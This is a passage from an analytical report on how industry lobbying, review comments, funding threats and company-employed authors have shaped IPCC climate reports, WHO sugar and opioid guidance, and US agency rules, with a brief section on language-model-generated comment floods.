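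Le Quéré's assurance fits the written stages, where authors rejected most comments even by Crippa and Bayer's generous measure. Some authors they surveyed were less confident, and one wrote that colleagues "might fear retaliation". The assurance fits the approval session less well, because one government's objection may remove a sentence however good the science is. The requirement for consensus, which the IPCC listed as a protection against lobbying, gives each government that power.

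### What survived in the final report?

The IPCC published the finished mitigation report in April 2022. In several cases it is possible to compare what governments had asked for with both the chapters and the approved summary:

| Who asked | Request on the 2021 draft | Finished chapters | Approved summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPEC | Delete the shares of oil, gas and coal reserves that must stay unburned | Kept the figures | States that "a substantial amount of fossil fuels" will stay unburned, without the shares |
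| Australia | Delete the passage on campaigns by oil and coal companies | Kept it | Does not mention such campaigns |
| Brazil and Argentina | Delete passages on the climate benefits of plant-based diets | Kept the finding that diets low in meat and dairy go with lower emissions | Refers to "sustainable healthy diets" |
| Saudi Arabia | Avoid the word "transformation" | Still use it | Uses "major transitions" in its main statement on energy |

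The chapters therefore support the scientists' view that the science was preserved. The summary lost more but kept most of its substance. The draft summary stated that limiting warming would involve "energy system transformations", with substantial reductions in fossil fuel use. The approved version has "major transitions", with "a substantial reduction in overall fossil fuel use". The finding remained, although Saudi Arabia may have obtained its preferred word, "transitions".

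The wording on diets changed more. In comments on the final draft, Argentina asked the authors to replace "plant-based diets" with "low carbon options". Crippa and Bayer include this request in a sample of ten comments and record that the authors did not adopt it. But the approved text uses "sustainable healthy diets" and mentions plant-based foods in a footnote, so "plant-based diets" was probably removed at the approval session, where the authors could no longer simply reject the request. Meat-producing countries seem the most likely to have pushed for the change, though a phrase can also change because a majority of governments prefer another one.

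The finished report does not show what governments kept others from adding. At the March 2023 session on the Synthesis Report, Finland wanted the summary to name fossil fuels as the root cause of climate change. Saudi Arabia objected and the line was left out, according to EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text of the Latest IPCC*. Governments instead approved an opening paragraph that attributes rising emissions to "unsustainable energy use", land use, lifestyles and consumption, as quoted in Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–19 March 2023*. SWP's *Knowledge Politics in the Context of International Climate Negotiations*, a German policy analysis, connects the arguments at this session to the interests at stake in the next round of pledges on emissions and finance.

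### Did governments delete "vested interests"?

Critics often cite one deletion as proof of corporate influence. They say that a draft named "vested interests" as an obstacle to climate action, and that the phrase was gone from the summary governments approved in March 2023. Inside Climate News' *Corporate Interests ‘Watered Down’ the Latest IPCC Climate Report, Investigations Find* covered the claim, along with reports that delegates had made changes that contradict the scientific evidence.

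The better-documented deletion seems to be in the 2022 mitigation report. Janata Weekly's *How the Corporate Interests and Political Elites Watered Down the World's Most* reports that the first draft included a warning about vested interests as a factor holding back the energy transition, and that the full report kept the mention but the summary dropped it. The leaked comments fit this account. Unearthed quotes a sentence in the 2021 draft that blamed slow climate policy on powerful groups with a "vested interest" in the high-carbon economy, and OPEC had asked the authors to delete it.

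This does not show who removed the phrase from the summary. Janata Weekly blames vested interests acting through governments, but offers no record of the decision. The authors could have cut the phrase to save space or at a government's request, or delegates could have removed it at the session. OPEC's request shows a motive for the deletion, but its comment was about a sentence in the draft report.

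The claim is weaker for 2023. The synthesis summary took much of its text from reports that governments had already approved, so a phrase that had dropped out in 2022 was less likely to return. Journalists may have applied the story of the 2022 summary to the 2023 one. The IPCC commits to publishing its drafts, so anyone could check whether the phrase was in the draft that governments received before the March 2023 session. If it was, the written comments could show whether a government asked for its removal.

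## How does industry reach a report without sending comments?

OPEC's request to delete a sentence about vested interests is on record because it arrived as a review comment. Companies can also get their employees appointed as authors, lobby at meetings, threaten a body's funding, or pay the researchers and societies whose advice the body will seek before drafting a report. None of this has to appear in a comment file. Outsiders learn about it mostly from leaks, lawsuits and journalists.

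### Oil company staff on IPCC author teams

DeSmog's *How Big Oil Tried to Capture the UN Intergovernmental Panel* counted people from Chevron, Saudi Aramco, General Electric and Toyota as authors on the Sixth Assessment's volume on cutting emissions. The chapter on cross-sector perspectives had two coordinating lead authors, one of them an Aramco employee, according to Truthout. A long-serving Chevron employee was a review editor for the chapter on energy systems, and so helped oversee how its authors handled comments, including any from oil companies.

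Julia Steinberger, an ecological economist at the University of Lausanne and a lead author of the same volume, told Truthout that none of this was secret but called it an untenable conflict of interest. The IPCC (2024) applies its conflict-of-interest policy to lead authors and review editors. Steinberger objects that someone who fills in the forms may still have interests at heart that are "more reflective of their employer".

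Jonathan Lynn, then the IPCC's head of communications, defended the practice to DeSmog. He argued that energy company staff have highly relevant expertise and that the IPCC also appoints people from environmental groups. He added that a single author would struggle to impose a reading of the literature that the rest of a large and varied team rejected.

The last argument works better for additions than for omissions. An author has to persuade colleagues to accept an unsupported claim but can leave out an awkward paper without anyone's agreement, although a colleague or reviewer may still bring it up. Coordinating lead authors also have more say than Lynn's "single author", because they run the chapter.

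No published study seems to have compared chapters with and without company authors. The finished volume contained plenty that oil companies would dislike, including the passages on vested interests that the approved summary left out, so company authors evidently did not control it. But the Aramco and Chevron employees worked on chapters that were not mainly about obstruction of climate policy, so the passages that survived in other chapters reveal little about the employees' influence.

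Protests have not stopped the IPCC from appointing industry employees as authors. In April 2017, 108 civil society groups asked it to reconsider two authors of its 1.5°C report, one from ExxonMobil and one from Saudi Aramco. According to Geoengineering Monitor, the groups considered the appointments a breach of the IPCC's conflict-of-interest policy. An ExxonMobil employee was still an author when the report came out.

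The argument returned in 2025, when the Saudi government nominated Mustafa Babiker, an economist who had worked for Aramco for almost two decades, to help lead a chapter of the next IPCC report on cutting emissions. Critics called the nomination "political capture", while a Saudi spokesperson replied that the country works constructively to make the reports reflect rigorous science (Mathiesen, 2025, *Saudis, US drive strife inside global climate science body*). The IPCC appointed Babiker in August (Mathiesen, 2025, *Saudi Aramco employee named lead author of global climate report*). Aramco is state-owned, so it is hard to say whether the company or the government gained a place on the team.

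### What the Global Climate Coalition got for its money

The Global Climate Coalition, an American lobby group whose members included oil, mining, car and electricity companies, disbanded in 2002. The Climate Investigations Center's *GCC's Priority* draws on minutes, memos and tax records from the coalition, which the centre released with DeSmog and another news outlet.

The coalition's science committee sent members to IPCC meetings to lobby scientists, and the coalition asked member companies to nominate employees as IPCC authors and contributors. From 1994 to 1996, the committee spent $182,650 on an "IPCC Tracker Fund", more than 30% of its total spending. That is about $61,000 a year, perhaps enough for one full-time specialist and some travel.

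The coalition's minutes record one clear success. It proposed wording that would let the IPCC's technical papers draw on a wider range of evidence, including weak research that the coalition favoured, and reported that the IPCC had "accepted [it] almost in its entirety". The IPCC had published six technical papers in 30 years, and it told DeSmog that they use only material already in its larger assessment reports. If that is right, looser rules for them would let in little that the assessments had excluded.

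The claim also comes from lobbyists who had reason to exaggerate a small gain when reporting to the companies that paid them. Even by their account, they needed "assistance from several countries", much like companies today that depend on an oil-producing government to hold up a sentence.

The papers also show how one interest can look like several. At the 1996 UN climate conference, the coalition had 28 delegates under its own name, and another 17 people from its member companies attended under the names of eight other organisations. According to the Climate Investigations Center, these representatives met again afterwards, compared notes, and drafted text for their own organisations and for the IPCC. Anyone counting submissions by sender could have mistaken these texts for independent views.

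The coalition spent much of 1996 attacking a finding it had failed to prevent, the conclusion in the IPCC's Second Assessment that "the balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence on global climate." It accused Ben Santer, a lead author of the chapter behind that sentence, of "scientific cleansing", meaning that he had edited out uncertainty after the review. It also placed newspaper advertisements calling on the IPCC to reissue the report. Bert Bolin, the IPCC's chair, called the allegations "completely unjustified", and the IPCC kept the finding.

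This dispute preceded the creation of review editors in 1999. The coalition may therefore have influenced the IPCC's procedures more than its conclusions, and the reports' readers more than either. Officials under President George W. Bush later credited the coalition with influencing his decision to abandon the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on cutting emissions.

### A threat to WHO's budget

In April 2003, WHO and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization published a report on diet and chronic disease by 30 experts from 20 countries. It recommended that sugar make up at most 10% of people's energy intake. Ricardo Uauy, who chaired the group, said the figure came from a 1990 report.

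The Sugar Association, an American trade body, told WHO's Director-General in a letter that it would ask Congress to challenge the US contribution to WHO, which was worth $406 million according to Mail & Guardian's *Sugar industry threatens to scupper WHO* (2003). It also asked the US health secretary, Tommy Thompson, to get the report withdrawn.

WHO published it anyway. Pekka Puska, the WHO director responsible, told Hagmann in *Nutritionists unimpressed by sugar lobby's outcry* that WHO had already considered comments on a draft it had put online and had seen no reason to change the recommendations. The association had cited the US Institute of Medicine to support its claim that sugar could safely supply up to a quarter of people's energy, but the institute's president then wrote to Thompson that this interpretation was incorrect.

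The industry did better the following year. WHO was using the report as the scientific basis for its Global Strategy on Diet, Physical Activity and Health, which needed the support of member states. In January 2004, someone leaked a letter in which a US health department official rejected the report (Dyer, 2004, *US government rejects WHO's attempts to improve diet*). According to Marion Nestle, a nutrition scholar at New York University who is unrelated to the food company, sugar groups enlisted senators from sugar-growing states, and the department sent WHO a critique that industry lobbyists had essentially written (Food Politics, *WHO tries added sugar guideline again*).

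The strategy WHO released in 2004 did not include the 10% figure or mention the 2003 report. It still advised people to limit free sugars, but gave health ministries no number to use as a target.

The experts' sugar figure stayed in the scientific report, whose text they controlled, but disappeared from the strategy, which governments had to agree on. Stuckler and colleagues wrote that the industry's earlier pressure had not changed WHO's sugar recommendations, which is true of the report but misleading about the strategy.

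It is less certain that the funding threat was the reason for omitting the figure. The American government may have had trade reasons to oppose it, and had a say in the strategy whether or not Congress was considering a cut. Nestle is a longstanding critic of the food industry, though her account of the lobbying is specific enough to check. There seems to be no public record of WHO staff dropping the figure to protect the budget. The omission lasted until the 2015 guideline, when WHO again recommended less than 10%.

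### The opioid guidelines that WHO withdrew

The Sugar Association made its threats in letters that soon reached the newspapers. In the opioid case, the alleged influence began years before WHO had a draft and did not become public until well after publication.

In 2011 WHO published guidance on national policies for controlled medicines, which include opioid painkillers such as morphine and oxycodone. In 2012 it published a guideline on treating persistent pain in children. In May 2019 two members of the US Congress, Katherine Clark and Hal Rogers, accused Purdue Pharma, the maker of the oxycodone pill OxyContin, of shaping both documents. WHO withdrew them the next month.

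According to a 2019 congressional report from Katherine Clark's office, industry's links to the 2011 guidance began with a research group at the University of Wisconsin that was also a WHO collaborating centre. The group wrote a guideline in 2000 that became the basis for the guidance, and it accepted more than $1.6 million from Purdue between 1999 and 2010.

In 2007 WHO ran a Delphi study, a survey of selected experts in repeated rounds, to decide which pain guidelines to write. According to the congressional report, WHO consulted organisations with opioid industry funding and doctors known for advocating wider use of the drugs. Purdue had given $1.5 million to endow a university chair in the name of one of these doctors. The International Association for the Study of Pain then helped pay for the WHO documents, according to the Washington Post's *Congressional report* (2019). The association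 had received money from opioid makers and from Mundipharma, a network of companies belonging to the family that owned Purdue.

WHO later planned a guideline on pain in adults. It intended to invite the same donors again and to find its experts with the help of several pain and palliative care societies, including this association.

The WHO's 2011 and 2012 opioid guidelines contained claims that suited opioid makers. *WHO formally retracts opioid guidelines that came under fire* (Retraction Watch, 2020) quotes the most criticised claim, that patients who take opioids as prescribed have "no need to fear accidental death or dependence". The 2011 guidance also put the risk of dependence below 1%, a figure Purdue had used in its marketing. The 2012 guideline set no maximum dose for children.

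It also dropped the middle step of WHO's pain ladder, which recommended milder opioids such as codeine before strong ones. This change fit Purdue's internal plans from 1996, which aimed to make OxyContin the drug that doctors "start with and stay with". But children's bodies convert codeine into morphine at unpredictable rates, which was a medical reason to drop it, so the overlap with Purdue's plans is weak evidence of influence.

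The sentence about accidental death and dependence is harder to defend. WHO acknowledged in 2019 that opioids carry risks of dependence and overdose even when patients use them as directed. It attributed the withdrawal partly to evidence that had emerged since publication, but some warning signs were older. Purdue had pleaded guilty in 2007 to false marketing that included training sales staff to claim OxyContin was less addictive than other opioids, according to The Guardian's *Purdue Pharma accused of 'corrupting' WHO to boost global opioid sales* (2019).

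WHO did not concede that a company had influenced the documents. Its *Statement on pain management guidance* (14 June 2019) said it was withdrawing them out of "an abundance of caution" about perceived conflicts of interest, which the experts had themselves declared, and because the advice no longer matched the evidence. The version of 20 June, reprinted in WHO's journal as *Retraction of WHO guidance on opioid use* (2020), put new evidence first and added that withdrawal would also address any issues of conflicts of interest. The Medical Republic's *WHO retracts opioid guidelines over 'influence'* nevertheless reported that the accusation "was found to be true".

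Purdue and palliative care organisations named in the report denied the claims. The organisations also complained that nobody from the two congressional offices had contacted them before publication. The leaders of the International Association for Hospice and Palliative Care (IAHPC) wrote in their *Message from the Chair and Executive Director* (2019) that the association had never acted for Purdue and had campaigned for cheap generic morphine. The association's 2013 application to WHO's list of essential medicines proposed generic morphine and ibuprofen and no branded opioid, so it seems unlikely that the application was meant to promote OxyContin.

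They also pointed out that the funders named in the WHO documents were professional associations, foundations and advocacy groups, but the main allegation is that manufacturers paid some of those associations.

The withdrawal also had drawbacks. Most people in the world live in countries where opioids for pain are scarce or unavailable, and hospice specialists said in September 2019 that the accusations were making it even harder to get morphine to dying patients in those countries, according to The Guardian's *US attack on WHO 'hindering morphine drive in poor countries'* (2019). The WMA (2019), the international federation of doctors' associations, objected that WHO had acted abruptly and without consulting the medical community.

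WHO (2025) has since replaced the 2011 guidance. WHO paid for the new work, with support from Belgium. One of the two chairs of the expert group came from the International Children's Palliative Care Network, and staff of the hospice association were among the outside reviewers. The congressional report had named both organisations. WHO evidently still wanted their expertise, but the pain societies were no longer among the funders.

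### Did these routes do more than comments?

The best-documented effect of industry comments on WHO's 2015 sugars guideline was a more cautious sentence about safety. WHO's 2011 opioid guidance contained a much bolder assurance of safety, and WHO left it in circulation for eight years. If industry money helped put that assurance there, the money had a far larger effect than any comment known to have changed a WHO text. A hostile commenter who read the opioid draft as closely as the Canadian Sugar Institute read the sugars draft might have got the assurance removed.

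Early influence is likely to have more effect than comments on a draft. People who help decide which guidelines WHO will write can affect a whole document, while commenters usually arrive too late to add a subject, as happened to those who wanted the sugars guideline to cover diabetes. The first readers of a draft also tend to argue about what is in it and may never notice the questions it leaves out.

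But across the four cases, earlier or more hidden efforts weren't consistently more successful. The 10% figure disappeared after the scientific report was published, following a campaign that newspapers covered at the time. The coalition worked inside IPCC meetings for years and could point to one change in the rules for a minor type of paper. In the IPCC and sugar cases, texts that experts controlled withstood industry pressure better than texts that governments had to approve. The opioid documents are the exception, and the dispute there is about the experts themselves.

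Cause and effect are also harder to show when the route is less visible. The Canadian Sugar Institute's comment, WHO's answer and the new wording are all public, so the link between them is fairly clear. For the opioid guidance, Clark and Rogers could trace payments and compare phrases, but they could not show what the same experts would have written without Purdue's money. Many pain specialists in the 2000s sincerely believed that doctors were too afraid of opioids. Some probably believed it partly because of talks and studies that manufacturers had paid for, so it is hard even in principle to separate the company's influence from the experts' own judgement.

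These cases are not a fair sample either. People published them because they looked like scandals, and successful attempts at influence attract more attention than failed ones. That would make the hidden routes look more powerful than they usually are. The cases could also understate industry's influence, since a company that shaped a guideline without anyone noticing would not appear among them. Nobody knows how many industry-funded experts have worked on WHO guidelines that turned out to be sound.

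Researchers know the total number of written comments, including rejected ones, which let Crippa and Bayer calculate an acceptance rate for government comments. No such total exists for lobbying, funding threats or company authors. A better approach would be to take every guideline on a subject over a set period and record which panel members had industry money. *Drivers of the opioid crisis*, which studies financial conflicts of interest on the panels that wrote opioid guidelines, goes some way towards this. Researchers would then have to check whether panels with more industry money gave advice that strayed further from the evidence of the time.

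## How could a large number of comments change a report?

IPCC authors must respond to every review comment, including those from companies. The number of comments alone could change a report in several ways, though each depends on conditions that often don't hold. Some of the best evidence comes from the IPCC's *Expert and Government Review Comments on the Second-Order Draft* (2006), a 185-page file of comments and responses on the Fourth Assessment's chapter on past climates.

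### Answering takes time

Working Group II received 48,142 comments on its two drafts in the Fifth Assessment. Suppose an author needs five minutes to read a comment, decide what to do and write the answer:

48,142 × 5 minutes = 240,710 minutes, or about 4,000 hours

At five minutes per comment, one person working forty hours a week would need 100 weeks to answer them all. Five minutes is only a guess, because an author can fix a wrong date in seconds but may need an hour for a comment that cites an unfamiliar paper. At an average of fifteen minutes, the total is about 12,000 hours.

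Hundreds of authors share the work of answering comments. Edwards reported about 320 comments per lead author for his volume. At five minutes each, those would take 27 hours, which a volunteer can manage over several months. Extra comments matter more when they all address one chapter. If an industry sent 1,000 comments to a team of ten, each author would spend another eight hours answering them at five minutes per comment, or 25 hours at fifteen.

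Answering a large number of comments takes time away from reading new studies. The workload also makes concessions tempting, because adding "may" to a sentence is much faster than going back to the evidence to defend the original wording.

A large number of comments puts no pressure on authors who can refuse a request as quickly as they can grant it. Peter Barrett, who reviewed the past climates chapter, sent nine comments arguing that it neglected the warm periods of the distant past, and a tenth listing references. The authors cited the page limit in all nine answers, five of which were almost identical. Barrett had a serious scientific case, but his nine comments achieved no more than one would have. A page limit gives authors a reason to refuse requests to add material, but not a company's request to shorten or remove a sentence.

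### Some passages get all the attention

The page and a half about geo-engineering received 53 comments in the first round, or 35 per page, more than three times the chapter's average. On the second draft, Palutikof and colleagues counted 42 comments on a single page, compared with an average of 16. At five minutes per comment, answering the 53 first-round comments would have taken the authors almost four and a half hours, compared with an hour and a quarter for an average page and a half.

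A passage that draws many comments may improve, or it may gain so many qualifications that nobody can use it. The authors also have less time for the rest of the chapter, where an error that favors a company could remain because everyone was focused on the disputed passage.

Reviewers do not see each other's comments until the IPCC publishes them, so many comments on one page can distract the authors and review editors but cannot directly distract other reviewers. The effect should be small if someone checks the neglected pages. In the Sixth Assessment, Working Group I asked its review editors to report sections that seemed under-reviewed, but this helps only if the editors have time to look for them.

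### Repeated challenges can add caveats

Authors under constant challenge might qualify a finding to make the objections stop. One exchange in the past climates file comes close to this. Stephen McIntyre, a Canadian critic of the chapter's temperature reconstructions, objected to a figure based partly on a new paper by one of the section's lead authors. The authors answered that they did not share many of his criticisms of the data, but had changed the figure somewhat "to reduce reliance on a specific paper".

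They may have been right to do so. Relying heavily on one's own newly published paper is risky no matter who points it out, and a single comment could have persuaded them. Richard Alley, a well-known climate scientist, got a caveat into the chapter with one carefully argued paragraph. He pointed out that some tree-ring records had stopped tracking the rise in measured temperatures, so tree rings might also understate past warm periods.

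The Spanish government complained that the chapter used too many expressions of uncertainty, while another reviewer, Eric Steig, thought it overstated how certain scientists were about abrupt climate change. Authors who hear both complaints have to go back to the evidence, because no wording will satisfy everyone. On a specialised subject where only manufacturers comment, there may be nobody to complain that a sentence has become too cautious.

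### Numbers can look like evidence

According to the first page of the comment file, the answer to one comment may depend on what other reviewers wrote. This is sensible because several specialists who independently find the same sentence misleading are probably right, but it becomes a weakness when the comments are not independent.

Suppose a specialist objects to a faulty sentence half the time and to a sound one only a tenth of the time. One objection is five times as likely when the sentence is faulty as when it is sound (0.5 / 0.1 = 5). If three specialists read the sentence separately and all object, the ratio is 5 × 5 × 5 = 125. If one specialist writes the objection and two colleagues submit it under their own names, the ratio is still 5. An author who counts these as three separate opinions will be far too confident that the sentence is wrong.

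Ross McKitrick, an economist who had published with McIntyre, criticised the chapter's account of their work and told the authors that he would copy his comments to officials in the United States and Canada. The authors replied that they had rewritten the section, and that they had received "almost orthogonal opinions" about it and had tried to strike a balance. Their reply is too short to show whether they meant a balance of the evidence, which would be reasonable, or a midpoint between the reviewers, which anyone could move by recruiting more reviewers for one side.

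Authors can avoid the mistake by grouping comments that make the same point and checking where they came from. This is easier for IPCC authors because they can see reviewers' names and institutions, but these can be misleading, as they were with the Global Climate Coalition's delegates in 1996.

### More detail than anyone can check

One long technical submission may give authors more work than a thousand short comments. Wendy Wagner, a law professor at the University of Texas, developed this idea for American regulation, where agencies must invite comments on a proposed rule and companies can challenge the final rule in court. In *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, Wagner (2010) argues that neither Congress nor the courts make anyone filter the information that goes into this process, so companies and other participants tend to send too much. Those who can afford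 to produce and follow a mass of technical detail gain control over the decision, which she calls "information capture". Groups with less money drop out because they can't keep up, and officials hear mainly from one side.

A legal article about American agencies can't show that this happens to scientific reports. Part of its argument also applies to the IPCC, which has no limit on the number of comments either. But nobody can sue the IPCC for ignoring an argument, so its authors risk less by rejecting a comment briefly. They are also specialists themselves and can turn down material that has no support in the published literature.

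Published material is harder to reject. If the cement association's engineer cites twenty papers in support of her lower figure for concrete, and an author needs half an hour to judge each one, that single comment would take ten hours to check. The author may reasonably read three and trust the engineer on the rest, or ask a colleague who knows the subject. Asking a colleague won't help much if the only people who know the subject work for cement companies.

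Review editors are supposed to notice when authors cut corners, but large numbers of comments affect them too. In a message in the IPCC's *Sign-off letters from Review Editors* (2007), Wolfgang Cramer explained that he had missed the deadline for approving the Technical Summary of the Fourth Assessment's impacts volume because he was "simply overwhelmed by the mass of review comments". He assumed the staff had already counted him as having signed off, and later confirmed that he had done "sufficient checking". *IPCC Review Editors Comments Online*, from Climate Audit, a website critical of the IPCC, describes 43 sign-off reports for that volume. All but five were the same form with "yes" to each of its three questions.

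An editor who filled the form with yeses may have checked carefully and had nothing to add. But Andrew Watkinson, a review editor for the volume's first chapter, listed about a dozen points that the authors had to clear up before their answers became public. In several answers, the authors said only that someone would do something, and he wanted to know whether they had. He also could not tell whether "NA" meant "not accepted"; it meant "not applicable". The authors replied to him point by point.

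### Vincent Gray's 1,898 comments

The best-known attempt to influence an IPCC report through the number of comments came from Vincent Gray, a New Zealand climate sceptic. According to DeSmog's *Vincent Gray (Deceased)*, he often introduced himself as an IPCC expert reviewer. In a statement reproduced in AGW Heretic's *IPCC expert reviewer* (2007), he said he had made 1,898 comments on the "Final Draft" of the Fourth Assessment. He probably meant the second-order draft of the physical science volume, because experts do not formally review later drafts.

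The released files support the scale of this claim but don't confirm the exact figure. Each comment has a reviewer number and a comment number. Gray was reviewer 88, and the past climates file includes his comment 791. If the comment numbers run in sequence, he sent at least 791 comments.

Gray's share of the comments depends on which total is used. AccessIPCC (2010), a website that annotated the Fourth Assessment from a sceptical viewpoint, counted 11,381 comments on the physical science volume, which would make his share 17%. That count probably covers the second round, because it includes government comments. Slides from UCAR, an American consortium for atmospheric research, give a total of over 30,000 for both rounds, which would make his share about 6%.

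Gray wrote a much larger share of the comments on the chapter about the causes of climate change. Dave Semeniuk, writing on a University of British Columbia blog, went through that chapter's 1,157 comments. The authors had rejected about 55% of them, and Gray had written around 90% of the rejected ones. That is roughly 570 comments, or half of the chapter's total.

Many of the reviewer's comments gave no supporting evidence. In the past climates chapter he wrote "Delete 'robust'", and elsewhere he called a whole section a succession of "extravagant extreme claims". The authors rejected both comments with "no basis offered for assertion". He called the Synthesis Report "a catechism for the believers in the global warming religion", and the authors replied that he had provided no evidence and requested no specific change, according to the IPCC file for that report. He could get a fuller answer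 when he offered an argument. In a later review he argued that individual thermometer readings are too inaccurate to reveal a small trend over a century. The authors explained why errors in single readings do not add up in that way, then suggested that he "read a basic textbook", according to Hot Topic's *Saturday snark*.

Gray complained that the IPCC rejected his comments without explanation. The two answers in the past climates file are short, but he had given no reasons for his comments either. The authors were more receptive to critics who gave reasons, such as Alley. RealClimate's *Transparency of the IPCC process* (2007), written by climate scientists who defended the IPCC, also reports that authors accepted many critical comments.

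Gray's comments may have taken up a good deal of the authors' time. At five minutes each, 1,898 comments would take 158 hours, though the authors could presumably reject "Delete 'robust'" in well under a minute. AccessIPCC found that authors clearly accepted 1,621 of 4,195 comments from people with another role in the IPCC (39%), but only 1,347 of 5,277 from independent experts (26%). Gray alone could account for this apparent preference for insiders. If the 5,277 include all of his comments and the authors accepted none of them, the rate for the other independent experts rises to 40%.

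Critics used the same kind of figure against the report. Tom Harris and John McLean told newspaper readers that the IPCC had rejected almost 60% of the comments on the chapter about causes, but did not mention that one person had written most of the rejected comments. A large number of weak comments can therefore damage a report's reputation even if they do not change its text.

Gray's failure is poor evidence about what a company could achieve. He sent all 1,898 comments under his own name, so nobody could mistake them for a widespread view, and he made little effort to hide his contempt. A trade association could divide its comments among forty members and give a plausible reason for each comment.

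Having comments rejected may also discourage conscientious reviewers more than determined ones. Joel Guiot told the past climates chapter's authors that he was frustrated because they had treated 90% of his comments on the first draft as irrelevant, so he would make only a few general remarks on the second. If others react as he did, a larger share of the remaining reviewers will be campaigning for a cause or trying to satisfy an employer.

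### When comments cost almost nothing to write

Gray had to write his comments himself, but a language model can now read a draft chapter and produce hundreds of comments in an afternoon, each with proposed wording and a reference. Authors still need as long to answer each comment unless they use such tools too. Fifty registered reviewers with 200 comments each would add 10,000 comments, which would take more than 800 hours to answer at five minutes each.

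An early test suggested that officials might not notice comments written by a machine. In 2019 Max Weiss, then a student at Harvard, used a language model much weaker than today's to write about 1,000 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme, which pays for health care for people on low incomes. He submitted them through the US government's website, where they made up more than half of the comments on the proposal, and later withdrew them. When he asked people to tell the machine's comments from human ones, they did no better than guessing.

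The IPCC is less exposed than that website because its reviewers have to register by name. A flood of comments from one account would look much like Gray's. It would be harder to deal with an association whose members each registered an employee and submitted the same objections in different words. Authors could no longer spot the campaign by looking for copied text, and each version could include enough evidence that they couldn't reject it in five words. False or vague references would also take up their time. Watkinson's chapter team had already spent time looking for papers that a reviewer had described too vaguely to find.

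Some of the same tools could help the authors. A model can group comments that make the same point, whatever their wording, and check whether a cited paper contains the figure a reviewer attributes to it. That would reduce the time pressure and make it harder to present one objection as forty separate ones, but the authors would still have to decide whether the objection was right.

Help from a language model doesn't make a comment worse. The IPCC accepts comments only in English, so a Thai or Senegalese scientist with a sound objection may benefit more from such help than a British consultant. But reviewers who upload a confidential draft to a public chatbot could break their promise not to distribute the text.

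The first draft of the IPCC's cities report went out for review in late 2025, when such tools were already in wide use. Once the IPCC publishes the comments, researchers could check whether reviewers from different organisations made the same arguments in the same order.

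## What do studies of regulation show about comment volume?

Researchers have seldom matched the comments on a scientific risk report to changes in its text. They have done this much more often for government rules, mostly in the United States. Before a US agency issues a binding requirement, such as a limit on a factory's emissions, it has to publish a proposal, invite comments from anyone, and consider them. The proposed and final rules are public, as are most of the comments.

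These studies suggest that extra copies of a comment achieve little. Businesses send most of the detailed comments and often get changes they want, but it is unclear how much the comments contribute to those changes.

### Do business comments change American rules?

The best-known study is *A Bias Towards Business?*, in which Yackee and Yackee (2006) analysed almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 low-profile rules from 1994 to 2001, about 42 comments per rule. Businesses sent 57% of the comments and public interest groups 6%. The study found that business commenters influenced the final rules and other commenters did not, and that businesses had more influence when they sent a larger share of the comments.

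Businesses can submit a large share of the comments even when they submit few. If ten companies object to a rule and nobody else comments, the business share is 100%, and the agency may give way because it hears no other side.

Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011), in *Rulemaking in the Shade*, directly examined the number of comments on 90 rules, nearly all of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rules limiting toxic air pollutants from large industrial sources. Law students read the EPA's log of contacts for each rule, then its published account of the main comments and its responses. They recorded whether each change weakened or strengthened the rule.

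Industry sent 81% of the comments and took part in every rulemaking, while public interest groups sent 4% and took part in fewer than half. On average, commenters raised 22 significant issues per rule, and the EPA made changes on 13 of them. Of these changes, 83% weakened the rule, usually by removing a requirement. The EPA rejected about a third of the requests to weaken a rule and more than half of the requests to strengthen one.

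Rules with more industry comments also had more weakening changes, with a correlation of 0.56. Differences in the number of industry comments could therefore account for at most about a third of the variation in weakening changes (0.56² ≈ 0.31). Rules with more public interest comments also tended to have more changes in industry's favour. Wagner and her colleagues attribute this to industry commenting more on the same rules, but it is a reason not to read either correlation as cause and effect. Expensive rules attracted more industry comments, and they may also have more requirements for the EPA to reconsider.

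The data have other weaknesses. The EPA rarely named the commenters in its account, so the researchers assumed that industry had asked for every weakening change. They could not reliably tell large changes from small ones. Two students coding the same rule sometimes disagreed, and their agreement score was lowest, at 0.36, for changes that public interest groups wanted. The researchers also considered whether the EPA proposes stricter rules than it wants because it expects industry to push back, in which case some of the weakening was planned.

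Most industry contact took place before the EPA had proposed a rule for comment. At that stage, the EPA logged an average of 84 informal industry contacts per rule, plus 86 written exchanges about information it had formally requested. Public interest groups averaged 0.7 contacts per rule. In an interview that Wagner and colleagues quote, a company official described spending about nine months on a 300-page draft regulation, full of technical data, and giving it to the agency before the agency had started its own draft. The official said it had "a tremendous impact."

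### Does an agency change what people comment on?

Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, tested the link between comments and changes more closely. They used language models to match 70,075 comments on 36 EPA rules to the obligations they addressed. An obligation is a single requirement, such as a deadline or a reporting duty. They could reliably extract obligations from 29 of the rules, for a total of 12,243 obligations.

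The EPA revised 69% of the obligations that five or more commenters had addressed, compared with 51.5% of the others. The association was weaker when Fan and Yao compared obligations within the same rule, possibly because some rules are unsettled and so attract many comments and go through many revisions. Within rules, the odds of revision were 1.54 times as high for the obligations with more comments (95% confidence interval 0.83 to 2.87), so the true effect could be zero or large.

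Most revisions were to obligations that nobody had commented on. Agencies evidently change a lot of text for their own reasons, just as the author in the pesticide example had already softened the verb. The EPA revised obligations that commenters opposed about as often (62.3%) as ones they supported (68.3%).

Fan and Yao probably missed some industry influence. More than half of the EPA's comments are attached files with no text on the web form, and many organisations comment this way. The researchers recovered the text of only 1,634 attachments, so their sample under-represents the detailed submissions most likely to change a rule.

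Other recent studies find that businesses have some advantage. In *Inequality in Agency Rulemaking* (2024), Carpenter, Dagonel and colleagues analysed over 260,000 comments on financial rules that followed the 2008 crisis. They found that wealthier organisations were more likely to comment and had more success in changing the rules. In *DOCKET* (2026), a dataset of 42.3 million comments, agencies adopt commenters' wording 11–26% of the time when they rewrite a provision.

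The type of request also affects how often agencies make changes. *When Will They Listen?*, an older study of economically important rules, found that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues commenters raised. They did so more than half the time when a commenter only wanted clearer language, but much less often when the commenter wanted a different policy.

### What happened to the EU's tobacco law?

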